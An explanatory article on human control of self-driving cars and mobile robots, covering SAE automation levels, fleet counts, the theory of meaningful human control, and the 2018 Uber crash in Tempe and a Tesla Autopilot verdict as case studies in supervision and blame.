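# Human control of self-driving cars and robots

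## Self-driving cars, mobile robots and the people around them

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose computer steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a driver for part or all of a trip. A mobile robot moves itself around a factory, hospital, pavement or home, and often handles objects there. Both sense their surroundings and compute their own movements, and both can be heavy enough to injure someone. Human control covers supervising these machines, taking over from them, helping them from a distance, stopping them, instructing them and understanding what they are about to do, in order to keep their movements acceptable.

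### How the machines work

Self-driving cars and mobile robots both run a loop many times a second. Suppose a robotaxi (a driverless taxi in a fleet) comes up behind a cyclist. Its sensors register shapes, which software identifies as a cyclist, a parked van and a kerb. Other software predicts where the cyclist will go over the next few seconds, probably out around the van. A planner picks a path and speed that leave the cyclist room, and a controller turns the plan into a steering angle and brake pressure. By then the cyclist has moved, so the loop starts again. Errors in early stages affect the later ones, so if the sensing stage misclassifies the cyclist as a shadow, the planner cannot leave room for them.

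Companies disagree about how much sensing a self-driving car needs. *Autonomous vehicles* (International Energy Agency, 2026) reports that the first robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, carried 40 sensors. Makers commonly combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, but Tesla uses only cameras.

Engineers used to write every stage of the loop by hand. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the change from early industrial robots, which repeated a programmed sequence, through adaptive cruise control, which made small decisions within fixed rules, to systems that derive their decisions from data. Learned models first took over much of the sensing, because nobody can write rules for recognising a cyclist in the rain, and then moved into prediction and planning. Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), the Chinese robotaxi company's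 unaudited quarterly results, describes a driving model that learns basic skills and then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it drives repeatedly through simulated traffic and the training favours choices that turned out well. In describing its own product to investors, the company claims that only this second stage can take a system beyond the limits of human driving data.

Robots are following the same trend. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and natural-language instructions directly into movements, so one model replaces several stages. Some makers now add a component that predicts how the scene will change, according to Counterpoint Research's market survey *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026).

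A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint contrasts "deterministic" welding and loading robots, which follow fixed rules, with "probabilistic" humanoids. The contrast is a little loose, because a trained network can always return the same output for the same input. Such a network is hard to control because nobody can read off its rules in advance or list the situations in which it will go wrong. An engineer can correct a faulty hand-written rule, but she usually has to retrain a learned model or put hand-written limits around it, and then test the whole system again.

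### The driving task and the six levels

The driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, speeding up, braking, signalling, and watching and responding to the road. The usual definition comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition of its standard on driving automation, excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving.

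Every automated feature is also designed for certain operating conditions, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. When the vehicle reaches the limits of those conditions or a part fails, either a person must resume driving or the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. The 2016 text treats this response as a separate ability from driving. A system may drive well on a clear motorway but be unable to bring itself to safety when something breaks.

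SAE's six levels depend on who does each of these jobs. Suppose Ana goes home by motorway on a dry evening. Traffic slows to a crawl, and further on a road crew has closed a lane.

| Level | What the car does | What Ana does | Who is driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns her, or brakes in an emergency | Steers, sets the speed and watches the road | Ana |
| 1 | Keeps its distance from the car ahead, or steers within the lane, but not both | Does the rest and watches the road | Ana |
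| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road throughout and corrects the car at once when it errs | Ana |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task in the traffic jam | May look away, but must take over when the car asks, for instance before the roadworks | The system, until she takes over |
| 4 | Does the whole driving task on this motorway, and brings itself to a stop if the roadworks defeat it | Nothing; she may sleep | The system |
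| 5 | The same, on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage | Nothing | The system |

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases its levels on the work that a system does on a sustained basis. Emergency braking therefore does not raise a car above Level 0, because it acts only for a moment. In everyday speech, people call Level 2 "driver assistance", but SAE reserves that name for Level 1.

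Ana's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 she is still the driver, even if the car steers for an hour without a mistake, because she has to watch the road. *Levels of Automation*, an industry guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of a traffic-jam feature that controls both lane position and following distance while the driver monitors the road and stays ready to take control at any time. At Level 3 she becomes the fallback user, who need not watch the road but must respond to a takeover request, the car's signal that she has to resume driving. Mercedes-Benz offered such a system, Drive Pilot, by subscription in two of its high-end models. According to the IEA, it worked on some German and American motorways in dense traffic and good weather, at up to 95 km/h, and gave the driver ten seconds' warning.

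### Why the levels do not rank quality

A level describes how designers divided the work between person and machine, not how well either does it. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on. She still has the role of driver, even though she is neglecting it. By the same reasoning, a Level 4 car remains Level 4 even if it misreads a junction.

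A level applies to whichever feature is engaged rather than to the vehicle, so Ana's car could be at Level 0 on the slip road, Level 3 in the jam and Level 2 once the traffic clears. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* also sorts trips by when and why a person must drive, which may be more useful to a traveller. She must drive throughout some trips and need not drive at all on others. On the remaining trips she must drive when prompted, either to stay safe or only to reach her destination. Ignoring the prompt could put Ana in danger if her driving is needed for safety, but would only leave her stranded if it is needed just to get her home.

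Carmakers also sometimes return to a lower level of automation. Mercedes-Benz dropped its Level 3 system from its latest model update in early 2026 and now offers "Level 2+", an industry label for hands-free driving under supervision. BMW reportedly plans to withdraw its Level 3 system too. The IEA points to the cost of the backup equipment that Level 3 needs and to rules that differ by country. The newer systems work in more places, but the driver must again supervise them.

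A self-driving car's permitted operating conditions can shrink while its level of automation stays the same. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It did so because three robotaxis had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions. Its cars continued to operate at Level 4 on surface streets.

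### Kinds of robot

Robots have no commonly used equivalent of the six levels for cars, and it is easier to sort them by where they meet people. The traditional industrial arm welds or stacks goods behind a fence, which keeps people away so that the arm does not have to detect or avoid them. A safety switch on the gate halts the arm when someone goes in. Collaborative robots share space with workers, so their makers limit the robots' speed and force or have them slow down as a person approaches.

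Wheeled mobile robots carry goods through warehouses and hospitals, and some have arms. The American company Cobot makes robots that push hospital carts at walking pace. Its founder told the Wall Street Journal that they lack the grip strength to shatter things. Most delivery robots are small wheeled boxes that carry food or parcels along pavements, among people who have had no training and may never have seen one.

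Humanoids have a roughly human shape so that they can do jobs laid out for people. Some weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), Mint reports, and those made by the Oregon company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory, so for now they are separated from people much as older industrial arms were. A two-legged humanoid is usually dynamically stable, meaning it falls over if it stops balancing. Other makers avoid this problem by putting the arms and torso on a heavy wheeled base. Market surveys do not always distinguish the two designs. Counterpoint Research, for example, discusses a wheeled two-armed machine in its review of humanoids.

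### Who may need some control

A car may carry a driver, a fallback user or only passengers. A robotaxi passenger has no part in the driving task but may badly want to affect it. In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone while police pursued it. Slade told CBS News that the car sped up and that he thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the highway for a residential street.

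Other people work at a distance. A remote worker may give a stuck vehicle advice or a route while its own system keeps driving (remote assistance), or may steer it directly (remote driving). The fleet operator decides where the vehicles run and what software they carry, which gives it a kind of control that no single driver had. After California's order, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in the other states where it operates, although California's DMV has no authority there.

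People outside the machine have the fewest ways to control it. A police officer has legal authority over traffic, but that authority only works if the vehicle recognises it. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer on Interstate 280 swerved in front of a Waymo to force it to slow. Road workers inside a closed lane depend on the car noticing the closure. A pedestrian can step back, wave or wait, but has to guess which of these the car will register. A person working beside a robot has more control, since she can be trained and may have a stop button within reach.

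### What differs from controlling software on a screen

Someone who dislikes what a program on a laptop is doing can usually pause it, think, and restore an earlier version of the file. A moving vehicle allows none of this. At 95 km/h a car covers about 26 metres every second, so the ten seconds' warning of the Mercedes system corresponded to more than 260 metres of road. A person who notices a hazard for herself has less. If she takes time *t* to react at speed *v* and then brakes with deceleration *a*, the car travels

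*d = vt + v²/2a*

before it stops. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking on a dry road (7 m/s²), that comes to roughly 40 metres of reacting and 50 of braking. The second term grows with the square of the speed, so a car going twice as fast needs four times the braking distance. Liu and Xu go further and argue that autonomous systems outpace human reaction and make direct supervision impossible. For cars this is too strong as a general statement, since a driver can often see trouble coming well before it arrives, but it holds for the last second or two before a collision.

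A second difference is the presence of bystanders. A person who installs an app has at least clicked on its terms, and a robotaxi passenger has ordered the ride, but a cyclist beside the robotaxi has agreed to nothing. The same is presumably true of the small child whom a humanoid robot kicked during a performance in China. Mint mentions that accident alongside makers' statements that they know of nobody seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid.

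Switching off a car or robot, unlike halting a program on a screen, can also create a physical hazard. A car that stops in a fast lane becomes an obstacle. CBS News lists robotaxis shutting down during a San Francisco power cut among other problems. A two-legged robot that loses power falls, possibly onto someone nearby.

### How many there are

Supervised cars far outnumber driverless ones. The IEA estimates that around half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 could steer and control their speed at Level 2, up from less than 1% ten years earlier. It put the world's robotaxi fleet in 2025 at 8,000 vehicles in around 20 cities, more than double its size a year earlier.

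That count is already out of date. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, though the target in the title comes from unnamed people cited by Semafor. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) that more than 1,000 of Waymo's cars are in Los Angeles. Pony AI says it had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September. WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to *小马智行* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Together, these three fleets have over 8,500 vehicles, more than the IEA counted across all companies a year earlier.

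Baidu's Apollo Go, which the same article places in 30 cities, and Tesla would add to this count. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) found 1,302 Tesla vehicles in the Texas register of automated vehicles on 11 November, up from 739 a month earlier. Registration does not show whether a car carries passengers or has a safety employee on board. Still, the world total is probably above 10,000. The total for 2035 is very uncertain, with estimates cited by the IEA ranging from 700,000 to 3 million.

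Figures for humanoid robots are less reliable. For 2025, CGTN (2026) cites an estimate of about 18,000 shipments from the research firm IDC, while Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, cites about 13,000 from Omdia, another research firm. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research counts more than 22,000, while TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. These are all shipment figures, so they are a poor guide to how many robots are at work.

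The two 2026 counts differ more on how the robots are used. Counterpoint assigns over 60% of shipments to entertainment, performance, data collection and research, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%. Part of the gap may be due to classification, since a humanoid rented out to dance at a shopping centre could be "entertainment" in one count and "commercial" in the other. On Counterpoint's split, about 4,000 of the humanoids shipped in the half-year went to factories and warehouses.

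## What it means for a person to be in control

Controlling a machine can mean causing it to move, being able to intervene, having the authority to decide what it does, or being answerable for it afterwards. The driver of an ordinary car usually has control in all four senses, so people seldom distinguish them in everyday speech. With automation, different people have control in different senses. Two people who disagree about whether a robotaxi is under human control may simply mean different things by "control".

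### Four senses of control

A person can cause a movement without controlling it in any other sense. If a passenger faints and falls against the steering wheel, he makes the car swerve, but he could not have stopped himself, he had no authority over the car, and nobody would blame him.

Someone may also be able to intervene without having any other kind of control. A woman walking past a small delivery robot could block its way with her foot, but she doesn't steer it, has no say over its route and isn't accountable if the delivery is late.

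The Highway Patrol officer who had to swerve in front of a Waymo on Interstate 280 had authority over the traffic but little else, and is not responsible for how Waymo's cars drive. A company can be responsible for cars it neither ran nor had any say in. If it buys a robotaxi firm, for example, it may inherit lawsuits over crashes that happened before the purchase.

Engineers and lawmakers who want a human "in the loop" usually mean someone who can intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that the ability to intervene is not enough. A person with a button may lack the information to know when to press it, or the button may affect only a small part of what the machine does. The person may also misjudge what the machine can do, so they never see a reason to intervene.

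### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets after launch without further human intervention. Campaigners, notably the British group Article 36, demanded that humans, not computers, stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars accepted the principle, but nobody had explained in detail what such control consisted of, so lawmakers could not derive rules from it and engineers could not design for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers then at Delft University of Technology, set out to provide an account that would cover cars as well as weapons.

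Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is her own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces might see someone lying hurt in the street and agree that he ought to help, but be unable to make himself go outside. He fails the first requirement because his behaviour does not respond to his reasons. A brainwashed person fails the second, because the reasons he responds to are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, and they turn the two requirements into conditions on the machine and the people around it.

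Their **tracking condition** requires the machine to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They borrow the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Applied to a car and a reason *R* to brake, the condition has two halves:

- if *R* were present, the car would brake;
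- if *R* were absent, the car would not brake for it.

Both must hold across a wide range of possible situations, though the philosophers accept that the standard will have to be a reasonable threshold rather than perfection. Good results so far do not prove that they do. The philosophers give the example of an image classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves and huskies very well, but did so by detecting the snow behind the wolves. It would have labelled a husky standing in snow as a wolf. Similarly, a car might stop for every pedestrian in its tests because it responds to the stripes of the crossing, and then fail to stop for someone who crosses elsewhere.

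The **tracing condition** requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the machine to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. "Tracing" refers to cases such as drunk driving, where the driver cannot control the car properly when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier decision to drink.

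Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person must both understand the system and feel answerable for it. They imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone means well and the organisation as a whole has the knowledge it needs, but no individual is in a position to prevent the mistake. This is one form of what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, describe a real case of missing knowledge from civil aviation. The pilots in the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, did not know the aircraft had the automatic system they were struggling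 against.

On this account, a machine can be under meaningful human control even when nobody is steering or watching it. If a self-driving car deals badly with cyclists, a city could improve its control over the car by giving such cars a separate lane, because the car would no longer encounter the situations in which it fails to respond to good reasons. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over the weapon, and is guilty because of that control.

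### Whose reasons should the machine follow?

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons are relevant, and usually several people's could be. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) arranges these reasons on a scale by how closely they relate to the machine's behaviour. A driver's intention to brake now is at the near end. Her plan to overtake is a little further away, and her wish to reach work by nine is further still. Traffic law and society's interest in fewer road deaths are at the far end because they apply to every journey. A Level 2 car responds readily to near reasons because the driver can turn the wheel at any time. A robotaxi responds mainly to distant reasons, which lawmakers and engineers settled before the passenger got in.

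The scale sorts reasons without ranking them, and its makers leave the ranking to society. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis at Delft, asked specialists in automated vehicles about a case where reasons conflict. An automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting when it catches up with a cyclist going at half its speed. The oncoming lane is empty, but a solid double line forbids crossing into it. Staying behind the cyclist neglects the passenger's reason for hurrying, squeezing past within the lane neglects the cyclist's wish for a safe distance, and crossing the line neglects the road authority's rule. The specialists put the cyclist's safety first and treated the line as important but open to exceptions. They also gave several reasons for the same manoeuvre, so a designer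 could not attach just one reason to each action. Suryana notes that the specialists were mostly from Western countries and that the wider public may rank the reasons differently.

### Turning the theory into design checks

Researchers at Delft have tried to make the conditions usable in two further works. In one, *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) propose four properties that a system of people and AI should have.

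1. Designers should state where the machine morally ought to operate as well as where it technically can. A person can use a hammer as a weapon, but its proper use is for nails. For a car, this means extending the operating conditions to include the values at stake.
2. People and machine should have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. If the driver believes that the car is steering while the car's software has handed steering back to her, nobody is driving.
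3. Nobody should carry more responsibility than her authority allows, or hold more authority than she has the ability to use. In short, *ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility*.
4. Records should link what the machine does to the human decisions behind it, including decisions about design and policy.

The third property is the most useful for judging existing cars because it reveals a weakness in a common design. A driver may have full authority to take the wheel at any moment but, after an hour of inactivity, no longer be aware enough of the road to do so well.

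Simeon Calvert and other Delft researchers took a more numerical approach in 2019 with what they call an evaluation cascade. Raters score everyone involved on four questions, with 5 as the top mark. For each question the highest score given to anyone counts, but the running result can never rise above the result of the question before. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report how this worked out for a car that either a person or a computer could drive:

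| Row | Question | Result out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does anyone or anything exert operational control over the car? | 5 |
| B | Is a human involved in that control? | 4 |
| C | Does that human understand the system and know how to use it? | 2 |
| D | Does that human understand her moral responsibility for it? | 2 |

The final result is the last score, 2 out of 5. The weakness was in what people understood. An engineer who looked only at rows A and B would have found little wrong with this car, because someone was clearly operating it.

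The scoring rule has a flaw, though. Because it takes the best score on each row separately, the high marks may belong to different people. Suppose an engineer scores 5 on understanding the system and 1 on feeling answerable for it, while the driver scores 1 and 5. The cascade records 5 on both rows. The tracing condition, by contrast, demands both qualities in one person, and here nobody manages better than 1. In symbols, with *s* for the score of person *i* on row *k*, the cascade computes

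*min over k of (max over i of s)*

where the philosophical condition, at least for rows C and D, calls for

*max over i of (min over k of s)*

The second quantity can never exceed the first, so the table may overrate a system on this point but can't underrate it. An arrangement of knowledgeable programmers and responsible commanders passes, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe exactly that arrangement as a gap.

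### The death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its own self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, states that the computer was driving while a human operator sat in the driver's seat, and that the road was dry and lit by streetlights.

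The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter account of the investigation, describes the last moments before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg, but did not classify her as a pedestrian |
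| 5.6 to 1.5 | Changed its classification several times and discarded her earlier movement each time, so it did not predict that she would enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | Treated her as a stationary object partly in the lane and planned to steer around her |
| Just after 1.5 | Reclassified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan |
| 1.2 | Was still travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h) |
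| 0.2 | Alerted the operator that it was slowing down |

Uber had disabled two safety features that might have helped. Its developers had switched off their own system's emergency braking and steering because these behaved erratically, so the car could only slow down gradually. They had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber said Volvo had designed this feature for a human driver and it was incompatible with Uber's system. Volvo's inattentive-driver detection was also off whenever the computer drove.

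The car's distance from Herzberg at each point shows how much these decisions mattered. At 40 mph the car covered about 18 metres a second, so it was roughly 100 metres away when it first detected her. With the reaction time and braking force assumed in the previous section, a driver needs about 50 metres to stop. An attentive driver would have seen Herzberg later than the sensors did at night, but could have stopped in time even if the car had travelled nearly 50 metres further before she came into view. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 21 metres away, and immediate hard braking would still have cut the impact speed to about 10 mph. When the alert came, the car was under 4 metres away, too close for anyone to act on the warning.

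The car failed the tracking condition by almost any standard. Everyone on the road has reason to want a car to avoid a person in front of it, wherever she crosses, but Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected an object but did not respond to it as a reason to brake. The car did respond to one human reason, the developers' wish to avoid sudden braking at false alarms, so anyone who counted only the developers' reasons could say that it passed. Calling the crash a failure of control therefore requires the moral judgement that Herzberg's safety mattered more than a smooth test drive. Hardly anyone would disagree, but the tracking condition presupposes that judgement.

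The tracing condition leads to the operator first. According to NTSB's *Highway Accident Report*, she was about 19 minutes into the drive. An interior camera showed her looking for long periods towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. She had the authority to take over and could do so by touching the wheel or a pedal. Like the drunk driver, she could not react at the critical moment because of an earlier choice.

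Less than five months before the crash, her employer, Uber, had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, Fortune reports, while its competitor Cruise kept two. Uber's test unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. The company later acknowledged that it had underestimated how hard the operators' job was. This matters for tracing because the engineers presumably knew that the car could not brake hard in an emergency and depended on an alert human, but the company misjudged whether a lone person could stay alert, and no one had the formal task of finding out. It is hard to identify anyone at Uber who both understood the whole arrangement and regarded its dangers as their own responsibility.

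The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. The NTSB makes such findings to prevent further crashes, not to determine legal guilt. Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the company's own estimate about a crash it had already studied closely, but it suggests that the developers were able to correct the technical fault.

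### Where the blame goes

Only the operator faced criminal charges. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and in 2020 they charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish traces this pattern through the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused much more on the operators'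 errors than on the systems that had confused them.

The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's description, which is about people who had little control over what happened. Vasquez could have looked up. It is more accurate to say that Uber designed a job in which a lapse was likely and could be fatal, and that only the person who lapsed was prosecuted. This criticism can be right even if Vasquez was guilty.

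A Florida jury divided the blame differently in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside.

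McGee had more control than Vasquez in three of the four senses. He was pressing the accelerator, he could have braked, and as the driver of a Level 2 car he had final authority over everything it did. The jury still held the manufacturer partly responsible for what it had sold him. The two cases differ partly because a criminal court decides whether the defendant is guilty, while a civil jury can divide fault by percentage. The nearest human is therefore more likely to be blamed when the state prosecutes than when a victim's family sues a company with money. The Florida verdict is also evidence against a strong reading of Elish, in which the operator always shields the manufacturer, although McGee still bore two-thirds of the responsibility.

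### Can anyone measure it?

Critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues repeat this criticism at the start of their paper. Veluwenkamp (2022) is sympathetic to the idea, but in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* he finds an ambiguity in it that must be resolved before designers can apply it. The scores in the evaluation cascade are raters' opinions expressed as numbers, so they are not enough to answer the critics.

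Suryana's thesis offers the fullest reply so far on tracking. It adds a supervisory layer to a car's planning software that estimates how well each possible path fits the reasons of the passenger, the cyclist and the road authority, and triggers a new plan when the fit drops below a threshold. A "balance function" penalises any solution that gives one party's reasons no weight. This worked in simulation for overtaking a cyclist, so the tracking condition is at least definite enough to program. But the curve for how fast the fit declines was chosen for clarity and has not been checked against human judgements, and someone still has to set the threshold and the weights.

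Tracing is harder to measure. In Suryana's simulator experiment, steering and pedal data gave clues about whether car and driver were working together but could not show whether drivers felt responsible, so researchers have to ask them. Suryana concludes that control comes in degrees, and one of the propositions attached to the thesis is that nobody will ever hear the sentence "This system is fully under meaningful human control". This position is sensible for a designer comparing two versions of a car but less useful to a regulator, who must either approve a car or refuse it.

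### Can a company meet the conditions on paper?

A manufacturer could name a responsible person, print her duties in the manual and make her tick a box, all without giving her meaningful control. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) suggests that something like this is already common. It reports a workshop at which 11 specialists from research, industry and government agreed that drivers' control at Levels 2 and 3 is often not meaningful. Drivers misunderstand their role, overrate the car and sometimes do not know which mode it is in. The participants distinguished nominal liability, which a rule can impose on anyone, from real responsibility. The group was small and invited, and Calvert and Zgonnikov caution that the statements are not necessarily their own views, so the paper is better evidence of practitioners' concerns than of how often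 drivers lose control.

Calvert and colleagues cite a study in which people took between 2 and 26 seconds to resume control of an automated vehicle, so a uniform legal duty to take over seems unrealistic for some of them. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who complained that nobody takes responsibility for making sure buyers understand their cars' assistance features. In interviews that Suryana analysed, users of Tesla's systems felt less responsible and less ready to step in during routine driving, but became alert again when they sensed danger.

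The reply to the objection is that a printed duty does not satisfy the tracing condition, which concerns what a person actually understands and can do. This is correct, but it makes enforcement difficult. An inspector can check a manual in an afternoon, but checking understanding means testing drivers, perhaps repeatedly as the software changes. The workshop proposed assessing drivers continuously. Suryana is more doubtful about relying on the driver at all. Another of the thesis's propositions is that an operator will go on feeling responsible only if she continuously perceives the situation as potentially hazardous. Carmakers would not want to sell a car that feels hazardous to its driver, and Suryana recommends that developers and regulators carry more of the responsibility.

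### Does a safer machine need less control?

If a car crashes less often than a human driver, letting a person override it may make it more dangerous. This is a strong argument against requiring a steering wheel or a person to hold it, but it doesn't count against meaningful human control as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it. Under their definition, even a fully driverless car can qualify if it responds to the right human reasons and someone competent is responsible for it. A car that avoids pedestrians more reliably than people do is, in that respect, more responsive to human reasons.

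The objection still has some force, because finding and training answerable people takes time. If the requirement delays a safer car by a year, people will die who might have lived. Defenders reply that responsibility itself improves safety, because people who expect to answer for a machine work harder to prevent accidents. This is plausible, and Uber's lack of a safety division is at least consistent with it. But Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that the link between better responsibility mechanisms and road safety still needs research, so the defence currently relies more on argument than on data.

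Even if automated cars reduce the total number of crashes, someone may still have to answer for those that happen. Participants in Calvert and Zgonnikov's workshop expected automated cars to prevent many accidents but also to cause some that human drivers would have avoided. The family of someone who dies in one of these will want to know why it happened, and they cannot learn that from a lower overall crash rate.

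### Can the law assign responsibility without control?

The law routinely makes people pay for harm that was not their fault. An employer may have to pay for an employee's careless driving, and a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect that it took reasonable care to avoid. A legislature could make operators pay for every crash that their driverless cars cause and consider the responsibility gap closed. Some philosophers go further and deny that AI creates any new gap.

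Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that compensation can work like this. Criminal responsibility usually requires more, namely that the accused had the knowledge, capacity and opportunity to act otherwise. To convict a person who lacked these would be unfair, and prosecutors would struggle to do it. Later work by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci separates four gaps that a single rule about payment tends to blur together:

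- nobody is fairly to blame for the harm;
- the people involved cannot explain to one another what the machine did;
- public officials cannot explain it to citizens;
- the people who design and use the machine do not recognise their duties or are unable to carry them out.

A liability rule compensates the victim and may give companies a financial reason to address the last gap. It does little for the two gaps that concern explanation, because a company can settle a claim without finding out why its car failed to brake. Lawmakers can also remove responsibility from someone who lacks control, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does for many driving offences committed while an authorised system is driving. Such a rule probably would not have helped Vasquez, because her job was to watch a system that was still being tested.

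## Supervising a car that does most of the driving

Supervising a car means watching the road and the car's behaviour closely enough to correct a mistake as soon as it happens. Level 2 driver assistance depends on this because the system may go wrong at any moment without warning.

### How supervising differs from driving and standing by

Suppose Ana's Level 2 car drifts towards a lorry in the next lane. If she were steering, she would be making small corrections constantly and would feel the drift in her hands. As a supervisor, she may not have made a correction for twenty minutes. She has to see the drift, judge that the system is not about to deal with it, and then act. A fallback user in a Level 3 car could be reading at this point, because that role only requires responding to a takeover request. Ana can't count on a request, because a system that has not detected the lorry will not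 warn her about it. Engineers call this a silent failure.

Many countries outside the United States approve Level 2 systems under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers. The regulation makes the driver responsible for the car's movements at all times, even when the system begins a manoeuvre. UNECE accepts that a system may not comply with every country's traffic rules, but considers that the driver's continued involvement compensates for this. The arrangement therefore depends on how well people can supervise a system that seldom requires them to intervene.

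### Why people are bad at watching machines

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft rather than cars. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they did not know how to automate, which tend to be the difficult ones. The operator then gets out of practice, although she will need more skill than usual when the machine fails. Designers also ask her to check that the machine is working properly, even though they installed it because it was supposed to do the work better than she could.

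Attention fades when little happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and press a key whenever it jumped twice as far. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Traffic is more interesting than a dial, so drivers may stay attentive for longer, but dangerous errors by the car are much rarer than the jumps in Mackworth's test.

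Even a driver who looks up in time may not understand the situation. The engineer Mica Endsley divides awareness of a situation into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Ana can perceive brake lights instantly, but to know whether she can swerve, she also has to remember or notice the motorcyclist who has been riding beside her rear wheel. A person who has been driving all along usually knows this already.

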